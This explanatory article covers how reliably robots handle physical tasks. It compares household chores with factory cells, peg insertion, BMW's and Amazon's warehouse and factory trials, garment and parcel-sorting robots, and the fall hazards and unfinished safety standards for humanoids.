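The steps of a chore are not really independent, because one cause can affect several of them. In simulated rooms, models do better or worse depending on how a person words the instruction, where the robot's joints start and whether something blocks a camera. A dark carpet could similarly make every toy in one home hard to see. Such shared causes concentrate failures in some homes. Suppose the robot never fails a step in the easier half of homes and succeeds at 94% of steps in the harder half. Its average is still 97%, but it would finish 65% of 20-step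 chores instead of 54%. It would finish all of them in the easier homes and only 29% in the harder ones.

### Noticing a mistake and trying again

The calculation so far assumes that a single mistake ruins the chore. People often make mistakes during housework, but if they drop a sock, they usually notice and pick it up. Figure's robot can sometimes recover from mistakes too. In one video, it missed the last object in the room, changed its angle and tried again. When it fails to pick up a duvet, it may step back, change its stance or walk round to the other side of the bed.

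Suppose that after a failed step, the robot notices the failure and is able to try again with probability $d$, and that each new attempt has the same chance of success as the first. The step then succeeds in the end with probability

$$s = p + (1-p)\,d\,s, \qquad\text{so}\qquad s = \frac{p}{1-(1-p)d}.$$

The first term covers success on the first attempt. The second covers a failure that the robot notices, which puts it back where it started. For a chore of 20 steps, $s^{20}$ gives these success rates:

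| Success rate of one attempt | No failures corrected | Half noticed and retried | Nine in ten noticed and retried |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 12% | 34% | 80% |
| 97% | 54% | 74% | 94% |
| 99.9% | 98% | 99% | 99.8% |

A clumsy robot that notices and corrects most of its mistakes can therefore finish more chores than a more precise robot that notices none. A robot that succeeds on 90% of attempts and corrects nine in ten failures finishes 80% of chores, while one that succeeds on 97% of attempts but never checks for mistakes finishes 54%. Correcting mistakes may be why a robot with simple grippers and no sense of touch can do as much as it does. The benefit of noticing mistakes is also another reason to add touch sensors.

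A slow robot has time for fewer retries. One that needs 75 seconds to fold a towel would have time for only one more full attempt within Figure's three-minute limit. Retrying also can't fix some mistakes, such as breaking a glass or pouring bleach on a dark shirt. If one step in 1,000 ended in such a mistake, the robot could finish at most 98% of 20-step chores even if it corrected every other error, which might be acceptable when handling toys but not wine glasses.

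It can be hard for a robot to notice a mistake, because it has to work out from its cameras whether the bag is tied or only twisted, and whether the drawer is shut or has stuck a centimetre short. Google has built a separate model for this kind of judgement. Hansen and Xu (2026) report in *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* that the model can spot a failed step and have the robot repeat it. They give it a score of 91.3% for finding key moments in a video but only 57.4% for judging how far a task has progressed. These scores suggest that software can often find the moment when something happened even when it misjudges how much of the job is left. They don't directly give the value of $d$, because a robot may need to recognise only the most obvious failures.

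极客公园 reports that GPT-6 has raised some roboticists' expectations here. Given an unfamiliar task, it can try something, check the result and change its approach, whereas a typical vision-language-action model may repeat the movement that failed. A retry with the same grip on the same slippery jar is hardly independent of the first attempt, so it will help less than the formula predicts. Changing the grip might help much more.

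### When a person steps in

A person can also do the noticing and correcting, as with 1X's humanoid Neo. According to 爱范儿, a remote operator in a virtual-reality headset has to take over for almost any action that is at all complicated, such as getting water from the fridge, loading the dishwasher or folding a sweater. 1X uses recordings of this work, along with everyday household video, to train its software to need less help.

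If an operator had taken over in one of Figure's trials, the robot would not have completed the chore by itself. But the owner of a Neo still gets a folded sweater when an operator steps in. For a service like this, the number of interventions per hour and their length are more informative than the share of chores the robot finishes alone.

A robot that succeeds at 97% of steps would fail about six times, on average, over ten 20-step chores. If it called an operator after each failure and each call took a minute, the ten chores would require about six minutes of human work. A robot that needed an operator to carry out every complicated action would require much more.

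This six-minute figure holds only if the robot can detect when it needs help. If it can't tell that a bin bag has come untied, somebody has to watch it carry the rubbish to the door.

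## How does a factory line do without dexterity?

Factory engineers try to spare robots from having to make judgments, such as whether a bag is properly tied, by deciding in advance which parts will reach them, where, and which way up. Factories had 5 million industrial robots operating in 2025, more than double the number seven years earlier, according to the International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally*. They installed over 600,000 that year, 59% of them in China, and the federation expects annual installations to reach 806,000 in 2029. Few of these robots are likely to have jointed fingers, given Brooks's doubts about how durable such fingers are.

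### A pin's route through the cell

Suppose a robot has to push a steel pin into a hole in a pump housing. It works in a cell, a small area that engineers have set up for this one job. The pins arrive loose in a box.

Somebody tips the pins into a vibrating bowl called a feeder. The vibration moves them up a spiral track, which narrows at one point so that any pin lying across it falls back to the bottom. The pins that reach the top all point the same way, and they slide one at a time to a stop where the robot collects them. The robot never has to find a pin in a heap or work out how it is lying, which is much of what makes a basket of washing hard for a robot to handle. Pins that fall go up again until they happen to lie properly, so the feeder doesn't have to turn them round either. These repeat trips do no harm as long as enough other pins are on the track.

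A conveyor brings the housing, and a clamp pushes it against fixed metal stops. The clamp and stops form a fixture, which holds a part in a known position while a machine works on it. All the housings have the same shape, so pushing each one against the stops puts the hole in nearly the same place every time, and the robot doesn't need a camera to find it.

The robot then repeats a path that an engineer stored during set-up. It doesn't have to interpret instructions or choose movements, so it doesn't need the recordings that a household robot learns from. It only has to return to the same positions accurately, which industrial arms do very well.

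The arm ends in a tool made for this pin, with a groove in each jaw to match the pin's width. The pin can sit in the grooves only one way, so the robot doesn't have to choose a grip. The engineer can also set the gripping force once, because the robot handles only these pins, which all have the same weight and much the same surface.

A fence surrounds the cell, and opening its gate stops the robot. Nobody can nudge the housing or reach across the robot's path, so the arm can move at speeds that would be dangerous in a kitchen. Some factory robots work beside people without a fence, but they usually have to move more slowly or use less force.

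Mistakes are also easier to detect on a factory line. A sensor can measure how far the pin went in, and that one measurement is enough to detect most failures. You couldn't detect a badly made bed with any single measurement.

### A tenth of a millimetre

The robot still has to get the pin into the hole. Whether it succeeds depends on how its position error compares with the clearance, the difference in diameter between the hole and the pin. An upright pin 10 millimetres across fits into a 10.2-millimetre hole only if its centre is within 0.1 millimetres of the hole's centre.

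Suppose that with the fixture, the error in each horizontal direction follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.03 millimetres. If the same housing were on a kitchen counter, the robot would have to estimate the hole's position from a camera image, with a standard deviation of 1 millimetre. A more precise arm wouldn't help, because the error would be in the estimate of the hole's position.

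These numbers are illustrative, but 1 millimetre is not a harsh assumption. *Accurate Pose Estimation Using Contact Manifold Sampling for Safe Peg-in-Hole Insertion* (2025) describes trials with clearances between 0.1 and 1 millimetre that started with errors of up to 5 millimetres in each direction and 5 degrees about each axis.

If the errors in the two horizontal directions are independent and each has standard deviation $\sigma$, the probability that the pin lands within a distance $r$ of the hole's centre is

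$$1-e^{-r^2/(2\sigma^2)}.$$

With $r = 0.1$, the robot succeeds 99.6% of the time with the fixture and 0.5% of the time with the camera.

Even 99.6% is not very good for a factory. *Rigid Part Mating* (Whitney, 2004), a set of MIT lecture notes, gives a typical cycle time of about 5 seconds for small parts. At that rate, the robot would handle 720 pins an hour and miss with about three of them.

Engineers therefore often cut a chamfer, a sloping rim, around the hole. If it is 1 millimetre wide, a pin that lands up to 1.1 millimetres from the centre can slide down the slope into the hole, provided the robot's grip lets it move sideways. The chances of success then become:

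| How the robot locates the hole | Plain hole, rigid grip | Chamfered hole, grip that gives |
|---|---|---|
| Fixture and stored path | 99.6% | Almost 100% |
| Camera estimate | 0.5% | 45% |

A camera estimate three times as accurate, with a standard deviation of a third of a millimetre, would raise the 45% to 99.6%. So in this example, a fairly good camera, a chamfer and a flexible grip could together replace the fixture. But the calculation leaves out tilt, and a tilted pin can get stuck after it enters the hole.

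### A grip that gives in the right way

Compliance is controlled give, meaning that the grip yields by a suitable amount when something pushes on it. Every gripper gives a little, but often in an unhelpful way. When the edge of the hole pushes sideways on the tip of the pin, the pin pivots about the jaws higher up and tilts. Whitney explains that a pin touching both sides of the hole can wedge if

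$$\theta > \frac{c}{\mu},$$

where $\theta$ is its tilt in radians, $c$ is the clearance divided by the diameter of the hole, and $\mu$ is the coefficient of friction. Here $c$ is 0.2/10.2, or about 0.02. If $\mu$ is 0.3, the limit is about 0.065 radians, or 3.7 degrees. A pin tilted by 5 degrees could wedge about 2 millimetres down, and pushing harder would not free it.

In the 1970s, engineers invented a device called the remote centre compliance to deal with this. It goes between the robot's wrist and its gripper, and its flexible links let the pin move as if the robot were holding it by the tip. A sideways push then shifts the pin without tilting it, and a twisting force lines it up with the hole. The device needs no sensors or software. In Whitney's data, the pin needed hardly any force once it had crossed the chamfer.

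Whitney also calculates that a heavy arm can't make these corrections itself. If a part crosses a chamfer at 10 inches (25 centimetres) a second and starts a twentieth of an inch off, it needs sideways adjustments at frequencies of up to about 50 cycles a second. No arm with a useful reach can move back and forth that fast, but a small, light device near the part can. A model like π0.7, which replans every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds, would also be too slow to make these adjustments from new images, so springs could be as useful to a modern robot as to an old one.

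Whitney advises planning large movements carefully enough to prevent errors, but expecting errors in small movements and finding a way to make the assembly work anyway. Tolerating these errors can also save money, because compliant devices let engineers use less accurate fixtures, as Laowattana points out in *Analysis of Task Constraints for Three Dimensional Insertion*.

Sensors and motors can now provide the give too. *A Unified Control Architecture for Macro-Micro Manipulation* (2026) reports that a robot with active compliance put a 16-millimetre peg into a 16.8-millimetre hole in an average of 6.56 seconds. Two other control methods took 19.35 and 29.77 seconds. Whitney called this approach costly and slow, but the 6.56-second average is close to his 5-second cycle. His figure covers the whole cycle for a small part, however, while the experiment started with the peg already in the gripper.

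A robot with some give can also miss and try again more safely. *Robust and Resilient Soft Robotic Object Insertion with Compliance-Enabled Contact Formation* (2025) tested a soft robot with the hole up to 20 millimetres from its original position and the peg tilted by up to 5 degrees. The robot succeeded in at least four of five trials under every combination of shift and tilt. It repeated an average of 0.8 steps per trial when nothing had moved, and 6.2 with the largest shift and tilt. A household might accept that delay, but on a factory line it would hold up everything behind the robot.

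In *From Reach to Insert*, Meng, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this a robot can learn. They fixed the hole in place but put the peg at random within a 5-centimetre square, so the robot had to pick it up first. A robot that only imitated human demonstrations succeeded in 76% of trials with 1.5 millimetres of clearance, 24% with 0.25 millimetres, and none of 75 trials with 0.05 millimetres. Reinforcement learning raised success at 0.05 millimetres to 52%, and adding touch readings raised it to 67%. With 75 trials per method, chance may account for some of the difference between 52% and 67%, but touch also cut the peak variation in force from over 50 newtons to 20.

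The software used the touch readings only during training, to judge how well an attempt was going. After training, the robot chose its movements from camera images alone. Touch readings used in training may therefore improve a robot's skill even if the robot doesn't rely on touch afterwards. Neither Brooks's argument nor the case of the woman with numb fingertips would lead one to expect this.

Even with the hole in a fixture, the success rate was 67%. That is impressive for a gap about as wide as a human hair, but useless on a line with a 5-second cycle, where it would mean a failure every 15 seconds on average.

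### Redesigning the pump

A chamfer, or sloped rim, makes insertion easier by changing the product instead of the robot. In *Designing Chamfers*, Whitney, Gustavson and Hennessey (1983) based the rim's shape and slope on how much force the insertion should take, and checked their theory by experiment. In *On The Motion of Compliantly-Connected Rigid Bodies in Contact, Part II*, Donald and Pai go further and argue that engineers should design a device together with the plan for assembling it. Their algorithm predicts how flexible parts will move when they touch, so a designer can test whether a product will go together easily and improve it if it won't.

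This approach, known as design for assembly, often begins with removing parts. If four screws, each with a washer, hold the cover on the pump, the factory has to put nine parts in place, including the cover. A plastic cover that snaps shut reduces this to one, and the factory no longer needs feeders for the screws and washers or a tool to tighten the screws. If each operation works 99.9% of the time, assembly would fail on about nine pumps in 1,000 with the old cover and one in 1,000 with the new one. The household chore formula applies here too, but engineers can reduce $n$, while a robot tidying toys can't reduce the number of toys.

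Designers also try to make every part go in from above. Gravity helps hold each part in place, nobody has to turn the pump over, and a simple arm that moves sideways and straight down can do all the work. Parts can also be shaped to align themselves, such as a tapered pin that centres as it goes in. A pin with two identical ends is better still, because the feeder can deliver it either way up.

Most of these changes make assembly easier for people too, but some can make repair harder. Donald and Pai's method can optionally make a device hard to take apart, and a snap-on cover that a robot fits in one second may take the owner ten minutes and a screwdriver to remove. Some of the dexterity that the factory no longer needs may therefore be needed later, when someone repairs the product.

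### Railways, roads and windscreens

Herbert Simon, an economist and a pioneer of artificial intelligence, wrote in 1960 that we can make something work well in a complicated and changing environment either by building in ways for it to adapt or by simplifying the environment. Langlois (2002), in *Cognitive Comparative Advantage and the Organization of Work*, quotes Simon and gives the example of crossing North America. Explorers walked and climbed, which people can do on almost any ground. Railway companies altered the ground and laid tracks for trains, which were much faster but couldn't leave the tracks.

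Simon expected computers to match human problem-solving within about ten years, but thought engineers were "much further from replacing the eyes, the hands, and the legs". His ten-year forecast was wrong, but he had made the basic comparison behind Moravec's paradox 28 years before *Mind Children*. His second option also explains how machines could take over so much handling in the meantime. In Adam Smith's time, ten men could make about 48,000 pins a day, or 4,800 each. By 1980, according to Langlois, one person could supervise 24 machines that together made about 6 million a day. The machines did not need a pin-maker's dexterity. Langlois notes that mechanisation often means radically redesigning the work, and the result may look nothing like the way people did it.

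The economist David Autor calls the same strategy "environmental control" and points out in *Why Are There Still So Many Jobs?* (2015) that it is so common that people no longer notice it. Cars work as well as they do partly because people have levelled and paved so much land for them. Roads, car parks and similar surfaces cover about 43,000 square miles of the United States outside Alaska and Hawaii, roughly the area of Ohio.

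His best example in favour of robots is fitting windscreens. Robots fit them to new cars on the production line, while repair companies send technicians to replace broken ones. The glass is much the same, but repair takes more adaptability because each car is in a different place and condition. The technician also has to remove the broken glass and prepare the frame, so the comparison doesn't completely isolate the effect of the place. Still, human hands seem unlikely to have a general advantage at fitting windscreens when robots do it all day in car plants.

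Factories can also spread the cost of a robot cell over many parts. A cell that cost $300,000 to design and build and saved 5 cents of labour on each pin would pay for itself after 6 million pins, which takes just under a year at one every 5 seconds, day and night. A family that spent the same amount rearranging its kitchen so that a robot could load the dishwasher, and saved $3 of labour each day, would need 274 years to recover the money. Even a $10,000 rearrangement would take about nine years. Changes to shared places like roads are easier to justify because millions of people use them, and some changes to homes might be cheap enough to be worthwhile.

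The robot can do without dexterity partly because the factory still employs people who have it. Simplifying the environment doesn't remove all the variation. Langlois argues that the faster a line runs, the more vulnerable it is to whatever variation remains, so companies surround it with maintenance workers, toolmakers, inspectors and others who can deal with surprises. When a bent pin blocks the feeder, somebody opens the gate and pulls the pin out with their fingers.

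### Tesla's Model 3

Car plants show where this strategy gets difficult. Robots do most of the welding and painting, but people still do much of the final assembly, when the car gets its wiring, seals, carpets and trim. A bundle of wires is floppy, and a worker may have to thread it behind a panel and push a connector home by feel. Robots can fit the windscreen, also during final assembly, because although it is large and heavy, it is stiff and goes in from outside.

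Tesla tried to automate more of this work for its Model 3. It had expected a highly automated factory, with robots doing final assembly, to lower costs, according to Gardner Business Media's *Tesla Dials Back on Factory Automation*. In 2017, its chief executive, Elon Musk, boasted that its robots gave it a competitive advantage, according to BloombergQuint's *Musk Tips Tesla Cap to Humans After Robots Undercut Model 3*. But Tesla missed its target of 2,500 cars a week in the first quarter of 2018, as SupplyChainBrain reports, and that April Musk agreed that the robots had slowed production. Tesla had also scrapped what he called a "crazy, complex network of conveyor belts". He said that excessive automation had been his mistake and that "Humans are underrated". *Tesla CEO Elon Musk Admits 'Humans Are Underrated'* (Korosec, 2018) reports that he was turning back to human workers.

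This episode is weaker evidence that robots lack the dexterity to build cars than people often claim. The one failure Musk described in detail was a conveyor system, which moves parts and doesn't need fingers. He also blamed too much new technology at once, according to Live Science's *Elon Musk Says 'Humans Are Underrated'*. When Tesla stopped production for the second time in a few weeks, it said one purpose was to improve the automation, so it wasn't giving up on robots.

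The household chore formula also shows how a line of quite good machines can fail. If 100 stations in a row each work 99.5% of the time, with no spare parts waiting between them, the line runs only 61% of the time. A worker who finds a slightly crooked bracket can often straighten it. An engineer who replaces that worker with a machine has to plan for crooked brackets or accept that they may stop the line.

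Manufacturers still seem cautious about humanoids. *AI and robots force an auto industry reckoning* (Huang, 2026) reported in July that most of them preferred task-specific tools and machines that work alongside people.

Stopping a factory line is expensive. At Tesla's target of 2,500 cars a week, a factory running day and night would make about 15 an hour, so a one-hour stop would delay about half a million dollars' worth of cars at the advertised price of $35,000. If a household robot stops for an hour, it may only leave the towels unfolded, but if it keeps going after a mistake, it could scald a child. Factories and homes therefore need different kinds of reliability. The position errors below come from the pin example, and the household times come from Figure's tests.

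| | Factory line | Home |
|---|---|---|
| Part variety | One pin and one housing, repeated thousands of times | Clothes, food, toys, glassware and whatever the family buys next |
| Position error | A few hundredths of a millimetre with a fixture | About a millimetre with a good view of the object; far more if it is in an unknown drawer |
| Cycle time | About 5 seconds for small parts and 60 for big ones | More than 75 seconds to fold a towel; up to a minute allowed for each toy |
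| People present | Outside the fence while the robot moves | Residents, visitors and children, often within reach |
| Cost of failure | A scrapped part or a stopped line, with a technician nearby | Often just a delay, but sometimes a broken possession or an injury |

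## What happens when robots work in factories and warehouses laid out for people?

Many workplaces fall between a fenced robot cell and an unfamiliar home kitchen. In a warehouse or a garment factory, workers repeat the same job hundreds of times a shift, but the shelves, trolleys and containers suit human arms, and people walk among them. A robot that could take over such a job without changes to the workplace would need less preparation than a robot cell and less versatility than a household robot. Most companies trying this have had to change the workplace slightly or give the robot only part of the job.

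### Loading sheet metal at BMW

In 2025, BMW tested Figure 02, an earlier model of Figure's humanoid, at its car plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The humanoids took sheet-metal parts from racks or bins and put them on a fixture, where ordinary industrial robots welded them. BMW Group's *Leipzig debut* (2026) reports that over ten months the humanoids moved more than 90,000 parts in about 1,250 hours, or roughly 72 an hour, and contributed to over 30,000 cars.

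A robot repeated one narrow task, loading three parts for each car. It had to place them to within 5 millimetres in 2 seconds. That is hard for a machine that is also keeping its balance, but it allows 50 times as much error as fitting the pin into a 10.2-millimetre hole.

Figure's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* lists the targets for the robots. They had to complete a full cycle within 84 seconds, including 37 for loading, and load all three parts correctly in over 99% of cycles. Nobody should have to pause or reset them during a shift. Figure does not give the rates they achieved, but it reports that the forearm failed most often.

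At three parts per cycle, 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, or roughly one every 150 seconds of running time. The robots may have spent part of that time waiting for the line, so this doesn't show that they missed the 84-second target. In August 2026, BMW's head of logistics at the plant, Ulrich Wieland, said of the company's humanoids that "they're still slower than humans", according to Carscoops' *Walking, Talking Factory Robots Are Here, But Humans Are Still Faster* (2026).

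The robots didn't make much use of their legs either. Figure estimates that they took 1.2 million steps and covered 200 miles, which comes to 40 steps per car, at about 27 centimetres a step. A robot on wheels could probably have moved between the rack and the fixture just as well. Sterling Anderson, the product chief of General Motors, thinks hands are useful in a factory but that "it's not clear that legs are", according to Carscoops. BMW is testing a humanoid called AEON, which has wheels for feet, at its Leipzig plant.

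BMW also picked a favourable part of the factory. The company says it chose the body shop because it was already highly automated, with transport robots delivering nearly all the materials. BMW still had to add barriers and partitions and improve the 5G coverage.

In the next job at Spartanburg, the newer Figure 03 will take unsorted parts out of large containers and arrange them on a trolley in the order the assembly workers need them, according to Torka in *BMW Group advances the use of Physical AI in production*. The parts will no longer have set places in a rack, so this should be a better test of how the robot copes with variation.

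### Amazon's fabric shelves

Amazon stores goods in tall fabric shelving units divided into bins. Mobile robots carry the units, but people have traditionally placed items in them by hand, more than 14 billion times a year. A single warehouse may hold over a million different products. Elastic bands across each bin keep items from falling out, so a worker typically holds back the band and the items already inside with one hand and slides the new item in with the other.

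*Stow* (Hudson, Hooks and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot system that does this job without a humanlike hand. A person checks each item and puts it on a conveyor, which takes it to one of three robot cells. Each cell holds up to 32 waiting items. When a shelving unit arrives, cameras photograph it, and software estimates how much room each bin has, including room the robot could make by pushing things aside. The software then matches an item to a bin.

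One machine hooks the elastic bands out of the way while the stowing robot picks up the item between two paddles with small built-in conveyor belts. If it needs to make room, the robot slides a thin aluminium plank into the bin and sweeps the contents to one side, using force sensors to measure the gap. The belts then feed the item in. If the gap is too small, the robot sends the item back to wait for another bin.

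Hudson and colleagues had people check the outcome of 100,000 attempts in a working warehouse:

| Outcome | Bin already had room | Robot had to make room | All attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stowed correctly | 90.7% | 66.7% | 85.9% |
| Not stowed, but kept safely | 5.7% | 23.7% | 9.3% |
| Dropped, damaged or otherwise wrong | 3.6% | 9.7% | 4.8% |

About 80% of the attempts were in bins that already had room. The overall success rate therefore depends partly on which bins the software chooses, and would be lower if the robot had to make room every time. A program that learned to predict which attempts would succeed raised the stowing rate by about 7% without improving the robot's hardware.

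In March 2025, the robots stowed an average of 224 items an hour, against 243 for people on the same floor. People were still faster at rearranging the contents of a bin. The robots came close to the human rate because several machines worked at once, with one opening the bands while another fetched the next item. Amazon did without dexterity in a different way from car plants, by leaving the shelves and goods as they were and splitting the work of two human hands among specialised tools.

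The shelves weren't ideal for people, either, because workers slowed down when they had to crouch or climb a step ladder. Hudson and colleagues estimate that if robots filled only the top rows, people would work 4.5% faster on average and wouldn't need the ladders. So a robot can be better suited than a person to some parts of a workplace laid out for people.

One person feeding three cells at 224 items an hour each could get about 670 items onto the shelves, nearly three times what one person stows by hand. But this leaves out the people who maintain the robots and deal with their mistakes. At these rates, each robot would drop, damage or misplace about 13 items an hour, or about one every five minutes. A fair comparison would also need to include how often people drop things. Hudson and colleagues treat some failures as worse than others. The robot loses only about 19 seconds when an item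 goes back to wait, but somebody has to pick up a dropped one. They wrote that Amazon was already using the system on a larger scale, after more than 500,000 attempted stows, but that expanding it further would require a "disproportionate focus on reducing defects".

### When the fabric changes

Amazon's robot can put back an item that doesn't fit and try another, but a robot feeding a sewing machine has to handle whichever piece of cloth is next. Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) reports that garment makers are trying out robots from the Chinese company Aitu in production. The robots separate pieces of fabric from a stack, lay them flat and line them up for sewing. Aitu reports a 97% success rate for separating the pieces, but only for one type of product and one type of fabric.

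A simple model shows why a different fabric might matter so much. Suppose a robot's finger presses on the top piece with force $N$ and pushes it sideways until it bunches up enough to pinch. The finger slips if it has to push harder than $\mu_f N$, where $\mu_f$ is the coefficient of friction between finger and cloth. The piece below resists with about $\mu_c N$, where $\mu_c$ is the coefficient between the two layers. The top piece therefore moves only if

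$$\mu_f > \mu_c.$$

Pressing harder doesn't help, because the force $N$ cancels out, and the extra pressure may stretch the cloth or drag two pieces together. A rubber fingertip with $\mu_f = 0.8$ would work on cotton with $\mu_c = 0.5$, but not on a fleece whose layers cling with $\mu_c = 0.9$. For the fleece, the factory would need a different fingertip or another way to separate the pieces. Stiffness and thickness matter too, because a limp fabric bunches up easily while a stiff one may slide off the stack in one piece.

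Aitu's general manager, Lou Lingtong, told Xinhua that adapting to unfamiliar materials is one of the main technical problems the industry still has to solve. 潮新闻's *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成* (2026) ("Humanoid robots enter factories at only 30% of human efficiency") explains that clothes factories want robots partly because young people won't take the jobs and partly because production is moving to small, fast orders. Small orders mean frequent changes of fabric, so a robot that handles only one fabric well is least useful to the factories that most need flexibility.

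Speed is also a problem. Aitu's chief executive, Zhang Hanwen, told 潮新闻 that the robot was only 20% to 30% as efficient as a person. At an exhibition in May, it took 10 seconds to bring a piece of cloth to the table. The robot also needs different hands for different processes.

Aitu nevertheless estimates that a robot could pay for itself in about 18 months. At a quarter of a person's speed, a robot working 20 hours a day would do as much as a person does in 5 hours. If it replaced only that labour, it would save about 60% of the wages of someone who works eight hours a day, or a little less than one year's pay over 18 months. The estimate is plausible if the robot, its maintenance and its supervision together cost no more than that, or if the robot has become faster since Zhang spoke.

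### Robots and workers on the same job

Some robots already beat people at very repetitive jobs. Xinhua describes a robot called the G2 that taps holes in aluminium seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds. A worker took about 18 seconds, so at its fastest the robot could produce about 40% more per hour. In another trial, at an electronics factory, a G2 completed 2,283 tasks in eight hours without an error. However, a robot that failed once in every 1,000 tasks would still have about a one in ten chance of doing the same.

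Sorting parcels has produced the most publicised contests. The robot picks a parcel off a conveyor, turns it so the label faces the right way, and puts it down. In May 2026, Figure broadcast three of its humanoids taking turns at this for 200 hours. They averaged 1,248 parcels an hour, according to 凤凰网's *深圳自变量机器人，把美国机器人一哥踢进斩杀线！145%效率，成本只有三成* (2026) ("Shenzhen robot company outdoes America's leader, with 145% of the efficiency at 30% of the cost"). *C'est la dernière fois qu'un humain gagnera* ("This is the last time a human will win") (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that on 17 May an intern at Figure competed with a robot for ten hours and won by 192 parcels. If the robot kept to that average, the intern won by about 1.5%.

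In August, the Shenzhen company X Square Robot broadcast a pair of arms with ordinary two-fingered grippers sorting 1,816 parcels in an hour, with a success rate of over 98%. 凤凰网 reports that the parcels were boxes, soft bags and cylinders in random order, whereas Figure had used standardised parcels. The article is promotional and covers a single hour, but given these results, it is hard to see what the rest of a humanoid adds to this task.

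凤凰网 also claims that the arms worked twice as fast as a skilled person, who it says handles about 900 parcels an hour. Figure's intern must have averaged roughly 1,270 an hour for ten hours, if the robot was working at its average speed. He knew that people were watching and may have worked harder than anyone would every day, but the difference shows how much these comparisons depend on which person is chosen. Even with a 98% success rate, arms handling 1,800 parcels an hour would leave 36 of them for someone else to deal with.

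### Paid work and pilots

A broadcast or a trial can show that a robot is able to do a job, but not that a customer finds it worth paying for. BMW's robots handled parts for real cars in a pilot, and Aitu's are in production trials. Such trials can be intermittent. A 潮新闻 reporter repeatedly asked manufacturers to let him see their humanoids at work, and they always declined, most often because the robots had gone back to the laboratory for adjustment.

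Packing online orders offers clearer evidence of demand. Physical Intelligence (2026) published an account by Ultra, a company that puts robots at existing packing stations in customers' warehouses. Ultra says its fleet uses Physical Intelligence's models and earns revenue across the United States. The robots have to cope with many kinds of item, soft packaging and other companies' machines, which had made the job too varied for conventional automation.

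One of Ultra's robots packed orders for a full shift at 96.4% autonomy. If this is a share of working time, people controlled the robot for about 17 minutes of an eight-hour shift. In principle, one remote helper could look after more than 20 robots, though several might need help at once. The service is useful before the robot is fully reliable because the customer gets a packed order whether the robot or a person is in control. The helpers' corrections also provide data for training the next model.

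Weave, another of Physical Intelligence's partners, has robots folding clothes at a laundromat in San Francisco. When Physical Intelligence added Weave's own recordings to the model's early training, interventions per load fell by half and repeated missed grasps fell by 42%. A laundromat is a useful step toward a home robot because the clothes are unfamiliar but the table and the task stay the same.

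Most newer robots of this kind run on models in distant data centres. Physical Intelligence's *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026) announced such a service in October and reported that some early users had trouble with their network connections, a problem that wouldn't stop a person from packing. Bringing robots into older buildings may therefore typically require network upgrades like BMW's improved 5G coverage.

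### When a robot loses its balance

Stopping the motors of a fixed robot arm usually makes it safe. A two-legged robot falls over if its motors stop, so the ordinary emergency stop can create a new danger. Brooks advises people to stay at least 3 metres away from a full-sized humanoid while it is walking.

He argues that a small humanoid that seems harmless is a poor guide to how safe a large one would be. If a robot becomes twice as tall and keeps the same proportions, it also becomes twice as wide and twice as deep, so its volume and mass grow eightfold. A limb moving at the same speed then carries eight times as much energy.

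Brooks's factor of eight applies to limbs moving at a given speed. For the fall itself, the difference is larger, because the taller robot's weight also drops twice as far:

$$E = mgh \propto s^3 \times s = s^4,$$

where $m$ is the mass, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity, $h$ the distance the centre of mass falls, and $s$ the robot's size relative to the smaller one. Doubling the size multiplies the energy by 16. Figure 03 weighs 61 kilograms. If its centre of mass dropped 0.8 metres, the fall would release about 480 joules, as much as a 10-kilogram weight falling nearly 5 metres. A half-sized version would release 30. Only part of this energy would go into a person the robot landed on, but part of 480 joules could still do serious harm.

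Brooks adds that a humanoid drives its legs hard to stay upright, so they may already be moving fast when it falls. One reader suggested cutting the power as soon as the robot detects that it is falling. Brooks replied that this wouldn't remove the energy already in the limbs.

Robot makers have several answers. Figure has put soft parts on Figure 03, which would spread the force of a blow but not make the robot much lighter. AEON's wheels may reduce the risk, though a wheeled robot that has to balance can also fall. On Brooks's website, someone writing on behalf of the maker of Digit, another humanoid, defended keeping robots and people physically apart as accepted practice throughout robotics. The writer said the company would have a robot safe enough to leave its enclosure in industrial workplaces within 24 months (by around September 2027), and called that estimate conservative. Brooks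 was unconvinced: "All future timelines are conservative until they are not."

The rules are also unfinished. IEEE (2025) found that most robot standards assume a machine that is fixed in place or stable without power. According to ISO's proposal for a new international standard, the standard for driverless industrial trucks leaves out robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover industrial sites.

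The new ISO standard was still a committee draft in June 2026. Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* says that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timetable, which would put publication in mid-2028. The draft covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, so it won't set safety requirements for humanoids in homes. A second part, on fitting these robots into particular workplaces, is to follow. China is drawing up its own standards, and Xinhua's *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots* (2026) describes a draft plan to finish them by 2028. They would cover safety and ways to test what the robots can do.

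### What a fence changes

Until humanoids are safe to stand next to, companies will have to keep people away from them. Following Brooks's advice would mean keeping about 28 square metres clear around a walking robot, so nobody could pass it in an ordinary corridor. This removes much of the benefit of a robot that can use the same aisles and doorways as people.

As in a robot cell, a fence also makes the robot's job easier, because nobody moves the rack or reaches for the same part. The robot must still handle any variation in the parts, but its surroundings are structured again. BMW's results with extra barriers are therefore good evidence that a humanoid can load sheet metal, but much weaker evidence that it could work in a crowd.

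A humanoid that works behind a fence also has to compete with simpler machines that could work there. Carscoops quotes Ben Armstrong of MIT, who says humanoids can be a "million-dollar solution to a one-hundred-dollar problem". The strongest argument for the humanoid is that a fence costs much less than redesigning the whole station, and that the robot can move to another job when the product changes. BMW found that movements its robots had learned in the laboratory transferred to the production line faster than it had expected.

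But separating people and robots can turn a small problem into an interruption, because a worker may have to open a gate and stop the robot to straighten a crooked part. Companies can reduce the need for people to enter the robot's area by automating deliveries too. At Spartanburg, the plan is for trolleys filled by Figure 03 to go to a set collection point, where an automated train or a transport robot will pick them up and take them to the assembly workers.

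## Can buildings and products be changed to suit robots?

For its next robot job at Spartanburg, BMW plans to change both the robot and the way parts travel to it. Other owners have similar options when a robot can't do a job in an existing space: they can buy a more capable robot, alter the space, or buy a specialized machine that does the job another way.

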